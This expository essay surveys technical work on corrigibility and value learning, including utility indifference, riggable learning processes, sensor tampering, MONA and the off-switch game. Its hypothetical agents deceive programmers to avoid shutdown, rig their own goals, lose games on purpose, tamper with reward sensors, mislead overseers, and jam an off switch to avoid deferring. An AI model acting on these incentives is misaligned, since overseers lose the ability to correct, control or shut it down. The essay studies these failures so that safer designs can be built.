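Armstrong's fallback, *value-change indifference*, does this by compensating the agent whenever its function changes. He begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and considers a donation to Oxfam a tenth as valuable. Someone else would have to give £9 to the malaria charity to make the donor indifferent to switching to Oxfam, because the donor still regards their own £10 to Oxfam as worth £1 to the malaria charity.

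The designers of an artificial agent can pay it in utility instead of money. Suppose the agent is maximising u, and a signal from the programmers tells it to maximise v. Its overall function changes from

U = u + constants

to

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + constants

Here u→v means that the signal gets through, and u→u means that a random process blocks it permanently. The process is there so the agent can calculate what would have happened without the change, and Armstrong suggests a chance of blocking as low as 1 in 10^100. The formula subtracts the first expectation, which is what the agent expects to achieve by v's standard after switching. It then adds what the agent would have expected to achieve by u's standard if it had not switched.

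Suppose the agent values cakes, and the programmers are about to switch it to valuing deaths. It can still make one cake or three deaths. If the signal is blocked, it will make a cake, worth 1. If the signal gets through, it will cause three deaths, worth 3 by the new function. So its function becomes

deaths − 3 + 1 = deaths − 2

and three deaths score 1, exactly what the cake would have scored. The agent has no reason to prevent the switch or bring it about. Without these constants, the switch would raise its score from 1 to 3, and it would try to provoke the signal.

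In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's utility function rewards ordinary work if nobody presses the button and shutting down if somebody does. If shutdown scores too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving its programmers. If shutdown scores too high, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely, and may even do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down. In their model, both incentives disappear if the reward for shutdown equals the most the agent could achieve without a press.

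The usual aim is that the agent should neither cause nor prevent such a switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself.

### What indifference costs

Armstrong proves that his agent acts purely as a u-maximiser before the change and purely as a v-maximiser afterwards. If the programmers might switch it to either v or w, it doesn't care which they choose. This indifference is a weaker property than conserving expected ethics. In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong says that an ideal moral reasoner could not predict changes to its moral system. His agent can predict them, but doesn't care about them.

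As a result, the agent ignores the needs of its future self. Suppose it values clips today, and its programmers will switch it to valuing staples tonight. It owns a factory that could make a million staples tomorrow, but it could melt the factory down today to make one extra clip. Melting the factory would reduce both the value of v and the expectation subtracted in the formula by a million. These changes cancel out, leaving a gain of one clip, so the agent melts the factory. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

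The agent can fail even by the standard of its current values. If it can make 10 clips today or 12 tomorrow, but not both, it will wait, because the formula compares the two options as if the signal were blocked, and in that case waiting would yield more clips. But the signal almost certainly gets through, and by tomorrow the agent no longer wants clips, so it makes none.

One commenter observed that the agent plans as though the change would never happen, and asked why Armstrong didn't just give it that false belief. Armstrong replied that his agent has no false beliefs: it knows that its values are likely to change, but its utility function gives it no reason to use that knowledge. The commenter was not convinced, because the agent's plans would be just as implausible either way.

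Another commenter worried that the agent would let a saboteur change its values. Armstrong answered that the agent would accept changes only through the processes its designers had specified and would resist any others. The designers would still have to choose those processes well and keep the wrong people from controlling them. Armstrong also acknowledged that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, and might build other agents that lack it.

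Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) compares this agent with one that is uncertain about its values. An uncertain agent wants to learn, but it may also want to bias what it learns, while an indifferent agent has neither motive. In cake or death, let p be the probability that the programmer will say "death". An agent that asks can expect

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3 = 1 + 2p

At p = 0.5, asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent wants to ask. But the value of asking also rises with p, so the agent would like to make "death" more likely.

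Armstrong considered adding constants that would remove the bias but keep the desire to learn. In this example, subtracting 2 from the death function does this. Asking is then worth 1 whatever p is, while not asking is worth only 0.5 at even odds. But he found many problems with the approach and could not get it to work in general. The right constant depends on what the agent can achieve. If the agent discovers a way to cause six deaths instead of three, the answer "death" is worth 4 and "cake" only 1, so the agent again has a reason to influence the programmer.

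## Learning processes the agent cannot influence

Constants like these remove an agent's reasons to influence the answer, but only until it finds a new way to cause deaths. A more thorough remedy is to make the correct candidate depend only on facts the agent cannot change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong and colleagues work out what this requires. Their agent has "one life" in which it must learn its goal while pursuing it. It takes a fixed number of actions and sees an observation after each, and these actions and observations together form a complete history h. A learning process is any rule that gives each candidate function u a probability of being correct after each complete history.

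Dewey's formula turns any such rule into a fixed function U over histories, even a rule that makes no sense as learning. Suppose clips are good if the agent writes "heads" in its logbook and bad if it writes "tails". The agent's U never changes, and it has the usual reasons to preserve U, but it picks its own goal by writing in the logbook. So besides having a fixed U, the agent must be unable to control the fact that selects its goal. Armstrong and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from U whether the agent could rig the process behind it.

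### Two definitions

The definitions use an environment, μ, to separate what the agent does from how the world responds. An environment gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of actions and observations. A deterministic environment specifies exactly what would happen under each course of action, like the states that solved the cake-or-death problem. The agent starts with a probability for each environment and updates these probabilities as it makes observations.

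A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if we can assign each environment its own correctness probabilities, P(C(u) | μ), such that for every candidate u and complete history h

P(C(u) | h) = Σ P(C(u) | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over every environment μ

The environment determines how likely each candidate utility function is to be correct, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. The agent therefore learns its values in the same way it learns ordinary facts.

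A process is *unriggable* if no plan changes its expected result. After a complete history, the agent's probabilities define an average candidate function:

e(h) = Σ P(C(u) | h) × u, summing over every candidate u

Let m be the history so far and π a policy for choosing every later action. The process is unriggable if, for every m, the expected average function

Σ P(h | m, π) × e(h), summing over every complete history h

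is the same for all policies. This is essentially plain conservation of expected ethics, applied at every point in the agent's life.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Its probabilities for the candidate utility functions depend only on the environment, and by conservation of expected evidence, no plan can shift the agent's expected probability for any environment. Some unriggable processes can still be influenced, and Armstrong and colleagues use an example about a family to show why.

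### Asking a parent about careers

A child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask either its mother or its father. The parent it asks will name one career, and that answer is final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. There are four environments, one for each combination of answers the parents would give. The learning rule stays the same, and only the child's initial beliefs about its parents vary.

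| What the child believes at first | P(banker) it expects after asking its mother | P(banker) it expects after asking its father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

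In the first case, there is one fact to discover, and either parent can reveal it. In the last case, the child already knows what each parent would answer, so it learns nothing by asking, and its choice of parent determines its career.

The middle case is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to say either thing. To see that it is influenceable, suppose that it isn't, so that each environment has its own probability that banking is correct. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", two equally likely environments remain, one where the father would also say "banker" and one where he would say "doctor". The child is now certain that banking is correct, so the two environments' probabilities must average 1, which requires both to be 1. So banking is certainly correct in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

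But the child could have asked its father and heard "doctor". That would leave the same mixed environment and the one where both parents would say "doctor", and the child would be certain that medicine is correct. By the same reasoning, banking has a probability of 0 in the mixed environment. This probability cannot be both 1 and 0, so no assignment of probabilities to environments works. When the parents disagree, the correct career depends on whom the child asks.

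### Losing at chess on purpose

This can be dangerous even though the child cannot make banking more likely. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent will play white and want white to win. If it lands tails, the agent will play black and want black to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two goals but not the sides.

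Whether or not the agent presses the button, it has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But if it presses the button, it will always want its opponent to win. Suppose it wins 60% of its games when it tries to and can lose whenever it likes. Not pressing the button has an expected value of 0.6 and pressing it has an expected value of 1, so the agent presses it and loses on purpose.

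Pressing the button reverses the link between the agent's goal and its side but leaves the average unchanged. This violates conditional conservation because, given heads, the probability that white's victory is good changes from 1 to 0.

### A richer set of environments

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same average function after every complete history. Each policy therefore has the same value under both processes, and the same policies are optimal. The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. This builds on *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018), which shows that any environment of this general type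 is equivalent, over a finite number of turns, to a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty is about the starting state.

The construction starts with the average function before the child asks anything, which is half the banker function B plus half the doctor function D. For each environment, it then adds the change that each possible question would bring about there. Where both parents would say "banker", each question adds ½B − ½D, and the total is

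½B + ½D + 2 × (½B − ½D) = 1½B − ½D

Where the parents would disagree, the two changes cancel, leaving ½B + ½D. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", its father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average over those two environments is B, as it should be. The child now has a fact about the environment to learn. But in the environment where both parents would say "banker", that fact is that banking counts one and a half times and medicine counts negatively, which neither parent believes.

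*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive equivalent. A ghost has a view about the child's career, waits until the child has chosen a parent, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child sees "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as before, but now a single fact, the ghost's opinion, determines either parent's answer.

The chess game can also include a ghost, which decides which colour ought to win and then makes the coin land so that the agent gets that goal, taking the button into account. The agent then has no control over its goal. But pressing the button still makes it play the side it wants to lose, so it presses the button and loses on purpose. The theorem therefore doesn't make the chess agent any safer. It shows that the agent behaves as if it were learning some independent fact, which may not be one its designers care about.

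The two family stories differ if the child can learn more before it asks. With the ordinary parents, the process is unriggable only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. Suppose the child finds its father's diary and concludes that he is 80% likely to say "doctor", while its mother is still at even odds. Asking the mother is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and asking the father is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the child can rig the result by avoiding its father. In the other story, a page from the ghost's diary would change what the child expected from both parents equally. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, this is typical, because processes that are unriggable but influenceable depend on a coincidence in the agent's beliefs, which tends to disappear as the agent learns more true information.

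### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. In the earlier example, the child's mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is correct. By the banker function, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. By the doctor function, they score 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both functions. But the child scores each option by the function it will have after asking, so it compares 9 for asking its mother with 1 for asking its father, and asks its mother.

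Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every candidate utility function gives a lower score to any history the first might lead to than to any history the second might lead to. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it follows its best policy. By their Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidates would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each candidate with another function, so that a mixture of candidates becomes the same mixture of their replacements, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

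The proof finds the last point at which two actions lead to different expected functions. In the family, asking the mother leads to one candidate and asking the father to the other. We then choose new candidates that both prefer the father by exactly 1:

| Candidate | Score for asking the mother | Score for asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The one the mother's answer selects | 1 | 2 |
| The one the father's answer selects | −1 | 0 |

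Asking the mother scores 1 under the utility function that asking her selects, while asking the father scores 0 under the function that asking him selects. So the agent asks its mother, although both candidate functions give asking the father a higher score.

The theorem doesn't show that every riggable agent gives up reward, since its actual candidates may be less awkward than these. But an agent's designers would have to rely on that. In *Reward function learning*, a household robot goes wrong with ordinary candidates. It is at even odds between cooking and washing, and it can set its own goal by pushing a lever. Cooking both pizzas is worth 1 if cooking is its goal, and each turn loses 0.05. The best plan is to cook the pizzas and only then walk to the cooking lever, which scores 0.8. If it had cooked and then switched itself off, it would have scored 0.95 by the cooking function instead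 of 0.8, and −0.05 by the washing function instead of −0.2. The walk reduces the score by 0.15 either way, and its only purpose is to make cooking the robot's goal after the cooking is done.

A small change can make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of an online forum. The bot earns a reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter, and it checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password. As long as it only checks passwords, it cannot influence who is entitled. If its designers let it message users to ask for the password, it can also tell them the password and collect a reward when they type it in.

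### Experiments on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the family example into a simple computer environment with twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south, and reaching either ends the episode. The money is worth 10 if banking is correct, the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is correct, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its career. If it asks neither, it continues to consider the two careers equally likely.

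The researchers compared this "standard" agent with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the correct career is the one its mother would have named if it had walked straight to her. They trained both by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. The true score in the table treats the mother's answer as correct.

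| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own standard | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
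| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the agent already knows what its mother will say, but it still walks over to ask her. Only an actual answer can raise its probability for banking to 1, so it spends four extra turns asking a pointless question. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money.

The second setup is the sophisticated version of cake or death. If the agent doesn't ask, it values the money at 5, half of 10, and expects 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for taking a turn. By the true standard the money is worth nothing, so the agent scores −0.1.

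In the third setup, the process is unriggable, and the agent does have an incentive to learn. It asks its father because he is nearer, and the round trip lowers its score by 0.3. It then scores 9.7 or 0.7 with equal chance, averaging 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent picks up the wrong object and its true score is −0.3. Its true average is therefore (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

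These environments are small enough that we can work out the best policies by hand, and the training runs mainly confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them. The comparison also depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the default had been to walk to the father, the standard agent in the third setup would have asked the right parent, and its true score would have been 5.2. The experiment shows what goes wrong when an agent can choose its authority, but not how a designer should choose one.

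### Three envelopes

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions about a reward function in an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward that somebody would have written in this envelope in an hour's time, if we had not turned you on.

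The first instruction, like Bostrom's sealed envelope, gives an uninfluenceable process, because the agent can't change what somebody has already written. The second is highly riggable, since the agent can write in the envelope itself. The third is uninfluenceable because, although the agent can still write its own message, it learns nothing from doing so about what would have been there if it hadn't.

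To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy π, as they did for the robot with the wristbands, and define

P(C(u) | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(C(u) | h), summing over every complete history h

For each environment μ, the modified learning process is based on the probabilities of the histories the default policy would have produced and of the conclusions the original process would have drawn from them. These probabilities depend only on μ and the fixed default policy, so the agent's actions cannot affect them. In the example of the child whose parents disagree, if the default is to ask the mother, then banking is the correct answer even if the child actually asks the father.

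Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair, which adjusts the candidates until the process is unriggable, but the adjusted functions can reward strange behavior that none of the original candidates rewards. Suppose the default button makes clips the goal, while a second button lets a fair coin choose between clips and staples. Pressing the second button would shift the average towards staples, so the repair adds half the clip function and subtracts half the staple function whenever the agent presses it. If the coin then chooses clips, the agent's function is 1½ times the clip function minus half the staple function, so it will destroy staples, which neither original candidate rewards. If the coin chooses staples, the agent values clips and staples equally.

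The counterfactual repair avoids such mixtures, but it makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour affects what people decide to change. An agent with the third envelope has no such influence, but for the same reason it will ignore a real message that corrects a mistake if nobody would have written that message in the agent's absence. Its designers therefore have to get the learning process right beforehand. Even for "ask a parent", they need to define "ask" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which is an unsolved problem.

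An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. *Reward function learning* lists several bad examples, including an agent that never learns anything, one that finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite, and one that follows the random answers of an infant. The same post says that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, and suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable if the process has other advantages. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to specify and to change.

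### Do people's values exist before the agent asks?

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact to learn, and it is unclear whether human values are such a fact. In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, the post's author says that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns about them, but the people also learn about themselves and form new preferences. The author thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated, because human preferences are too contradictory and incomplete for people to answer without forming new ones. If so, an AI that helps people work out what they want also changes what they want.

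One commenter thought a cleaner separation was possible, in which the AI would learn to predict values from human-labelled examples in a part of the system that did not model how its questions affected people. It would request the most informative labels. The author replied that the most informative series of questions might lead people to ask for a lobotomy. The commenter answered that a system that conserved expected evidence could never expect its questions to favour any particular conclusion. This is true, but it amounts to requiring that the process be unriggable, and the chess agent meets that requirement.

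Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which contained an earlier version of the definition, disagreed about whether a person's values exist before the behaviour an agent observes. One argued that values already exist in the algorithm the person's brain is running, which precedes any behaviour. This commenter asked why anyone should care now about the result of long reflection if values appeared only then. Another distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time and staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about the long-run future of the universe. On this view, narrow values mostly exist at the start, so an agent could infer them from behaviour. Ambitious values emerge only when people reflect and make their preferences coherent, so they cannot have caused the behaviour the agent observes.

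The distinction matters for the third envelope. People would probably have written much the same thing about having a nice time whatever the details of the hypothetical, but what they wrote about the far future might have depended on whom they had talked to that week. The agent can't influence the answer in either case, but in the second the choice of default policy does much to determine the values.

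### The agent's own choice as evidence

So far the agent has learned only from observations. Armstrong and colleagues build this into their definitions by judging an environment on how well it predicts the observations, given the actions. The actions alone are therefore not evidence about the environment. An agent that also treated its own choices as evidence could rig the result while appearing to learn honestly.

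*Reward function learning* uses the robot with the levers to show how this can happen. Suppose that whenever the robot's plan ends with pushing the cooking lever, the robot is certain from the start that cooking is correct. Its probabilities then never move in a predictable direction, because they start at their final values. They obey the rules for evidence, but the robot still picks its goal by picking a plan. The post therefore counts a process as unriggable only if present probabilities equal expected future ones and do not depend on the agent's policy.

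A different problem arises when the agent cannot control the fact that selects its utility function, but its choice is correlated with that fact. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots that do not know their own utility functions. Half of them love smoking and value it at +10, while the rest value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and will destroy all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot has one part that makes decisions using its true utility function and another that holds its beliefs but has no access to that function, so the robot can learn what it values only by watching what it does.

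Smoking has no effect on whether a robot dies, so a smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an act, smokes. One that follows evidential decision theory treats smoking as a sign that it is on the hunter's list. Suppose every robot smokes by accident at least 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time, a robot that smokes has roughly a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with 50% for one that doesn't. The extra ten percentage points of risk lower its expected utility by 10, which is exactly what smoking adds. These smoke-lovers therefore settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time, giving up nearly all the smoking they would enjoy only to avoid evidence that they are smoke-lovers.

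But causal decision theory also has an awkward case, raised in the discussion of the post. A magic sword leads good people to heroic deeds, which good people value at +10, and curses evil people with an itch that everybody values at −100. People don't know which kind they are. A good person still sees some value in heroism, so they would rate taking the sword while evil at −90. At even odds, a good person who follows causal decision theory expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and leaves the sword alone. A good person who follows evidential decision theory can reason that no evil person would take the sword, so taking it would show they are good. The commenter who proposed the case thought leaving the sword was correct given the information available. If people could notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword, that would be evidence they were good, and they could take it.

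These puzzles arise because part of the agent acts on a utility function that another part doesn't know, so its choices reveal information about that function. The post itself calls this split a bad design. The coin-flip agent has no such split. It knows all of U, and it would do the same calculation and press the same button whether its coin had landed heads or tails, so it learns nothing about the coin from its choice. The same problem could arise if its designers stored the result of the toss somewhere that affected its decisions but not its beliefs.

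### Restricting what the agent may do

Designers can forbid actions that would corrupt the evidence instead of changing what counts as correct. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) does this for an agent that learns its utility function from a reward signal. A judge observes the world state s and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent sees only the reward its sensor reports, and it can tamper with the sensor.

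In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. An agent without restrictions will lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports +1. After a lost game and a reward of +1, Bayes' rule makes the agent certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so its designers gain nothing by having it learn a utility function.

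Their restriction uses two sets of probabilities that the agent already has. B(r | s) is the probability that it will see reward r in state s, taking into account any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, according to its beliefs about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

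If the agent loses with the sensor stuck at +1, it is certain to see +1, but the probability that losing is worth +1 is only 1/3, so the restriction rules out this option. Losing with a working sensor is permitted, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The proof is short. When B and C agree, the agent's expected probability for each candidate after seeing the reward equals its present one, as conservation of expected ethics requires. The value of an action then reduces to

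V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summing over every state s and candidate u

This formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn. In Everitt and Hutter's example, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

This restriction spares designers from having to list every way of tampering with a sensor. They do need C to match B wherever the sensor is honest, which they can arrange by starting from a few situations they know to be honest. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with ten candidate functions, seven levels of reward and twenty states. Each state combined one of five situations with a sensor that was honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. Two well-chosen honest states were enough for the agent to recover C. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a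 sensor stuck at +3, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor.

Reversing the sensor can pass the test, even though the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. If the agent thinks losing is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, it expects to see each reward half the time, whether the sensor is accurate or reversed. In the toy model, the reversed sensor usually failed only because the agent's initial probabilities were unequal. As with unriggable processes, the restriction constrains only averages. Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so a reversed signal brings it no benefit. An agent that went on to play more games could benefit from having learned that losing was good, as the chess agent with the button does. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences of actions as an open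 question.

### Recent work on the same incentives

Work on current AI systems describes a physical version of the second envelope. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, beyond its reach. For a general-purpose AI, however, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the environment. An agent that maximises the number in that memory can therefore influence the number, just as an agent told to maximise whatever somebody will write in an hour can influence what they write. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to the people who specify and enforce the goal, since an agent has a reason to change what they do if they stand in its way. It cites two designs that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards: counterfactual evaluation, as in the third envelope,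 and having the agent judge all futures by its present reward function.

*MONA* (2025) instead trains the agent to choose each action only for that step's reward plus an overseer's approval of the action, and leaves all later rewards out of its objective. The paper uses a criterion from earlier work on causal diagrams, by which an agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. In the family example, such a path runs from the child's question, through the correct career, to the child's score, and an uninfluenceable process cuts it between the question and the correct career. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. A MONA agent would therefore not act now to rig its later goal. But it still has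 an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, so it may gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

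## Deferring to people who know more about the function

An agent with a meta-utility function might want its overseer's honest judgement if the overseer knows the selecting fact, whereas a MONA agent wants its overseer's approval. Suppose clips are good if Alice wants them and bad if she doesn't, and only Alice knows whether she wants them. When she reaches for the agent's off switch, the agent learns something about its own utility function, so it has a reason to let her press it.

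An agent that lets people correct it or switch it off is called *corrigible*. Soares and colleagues tried to get this behaviour by giving the agent a reward for shutdown that exactly matched what it would lose. The hope here is that the agent needs no such balancing, because it will accept correction for the same reason it would look at the coin.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ, the selecting fact, is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and has to learn more about it from what the person does. The full definition also specifies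 how actions change the state and how much less later rewards count. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives that definition in compact form.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert who acts as though nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, the person benefits if the robot understands them, so they have a reason to teach it. Suppose someone values a clip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. They can make two clips, two staples or one of each by hand, and then the robot can make 100 clips, 100 staples or 60 of each. If the person were working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two staples will probably infer a clear preference for staples and make 100 more, worth 51. If the person makes one of each and the robot infers that they value both about equally, it makes 60 of each,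 worth 60. The person loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 9 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not optimal in these games, which researchers now usually call *assistance games*.

### The off-switch game

The same researchers then applied the framework to a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an act worth U to a person. The person knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only probabilities for its value. The robot moves first and can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

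| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would allow the act | Payoff if the person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the act and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational person allows the act when U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise, so

acting = E(U)

switching off = 0

waiting = E(max(U, 0))

Waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is Good's theorem again, with the person's decision as the free evidence.

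Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then

acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits, and it would give up anything worth less than 4 to keep its off switch working. A robot that was 99% sure the act was good would still wait, although waiting would gain it only 0.1 (9.9 instead of 9.8).

This works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the person tossed a coin, waiting would be worth half of 2, which is 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch used this way to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about what anyone wants.

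*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that Nature draws U at the start and only the person sees it. Both players then know all the rules, but the robot, like the coin-flip agent, lacks a fact.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way U turned out. Waiting then yields the good act less often and the bad act some of the time:

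waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, if the robot gives the act a probability p of being good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so the robot waits only when

e < 1 − p

Suppose a robot believes with probability p that its planned action is good, and the person who can switch it off misjudges the action with probability e. The robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it is 60% confident that the action is good, it defers to a person who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence the person must be wrong less than 1% of the time. If p is below one half, the robot would switch itself off if it had to decide alone, so it defers only when e is less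 than p. The robot therefore becomes less willing to defer to a fallible person as evidence moves p toward either 0 or 1.

Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also prove that waiting is optimal for a robot certain of U only if the person is perfectly rational.

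Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows the act is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person is wrong about 38% of the time when U is +5 or −5, 27% of the time at 10, and less than 1% of the time at 50. If the robot's beliefs about U form a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

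Δ = σ² × E(slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the person's chance of allowing the act rises with U, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow the act when U is higher. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term.

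A designer could keep σ² large by making the robot distrust its evidence. The robot would then defer more but be less useful. In the researchers' calculations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Requiring a given strength of deference reduced that value more when the robot had more acts to choose from.

This also assumes that asking doesn't reduce utility. With a perfect judge, the advantage of waiting is 10 × (1 − p), so a robot that is 99% sure (p = 0.99) would stop asking if each interruption reduced utility by more than 0.1.

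### Fully updated deference

Near the end of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a limitation of the model, which is that the robot has only one source of information about U. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection to the whole approach, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. The argument runs as follows:

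1. The robot defers because it believes that what people do depends on which candidate function is correct.
2. It can therefore find out which candidate is correct by watching and questioning people, without letting them switch it off.
3. Once it has learned all it can in this way, their decision about the switch tells it nothing new.
4. A very capable robot will then achieve more by its own function than people would achieve after switching it off.
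5. The robot can foresee this, so it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still uncertain.

Suppose the person in the earlier example errs 10% of the time when deciding on the spot, so that waiting is worth 5. The robot could instead jam the switch, study the person for a month, and then decide with only a 2% chance of error. That is worth 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, so the robot jams the switch unless the delay reduces this value by at least 0.8. If the person never made mistakes, waiting would already be worth 6, and jamming the switch could not be worth more. The objection therefore depends on people being fallible, which few would dispute, or at least on their being worse at deciding about the switch than the robot could become by studying their behaviour as a whole.

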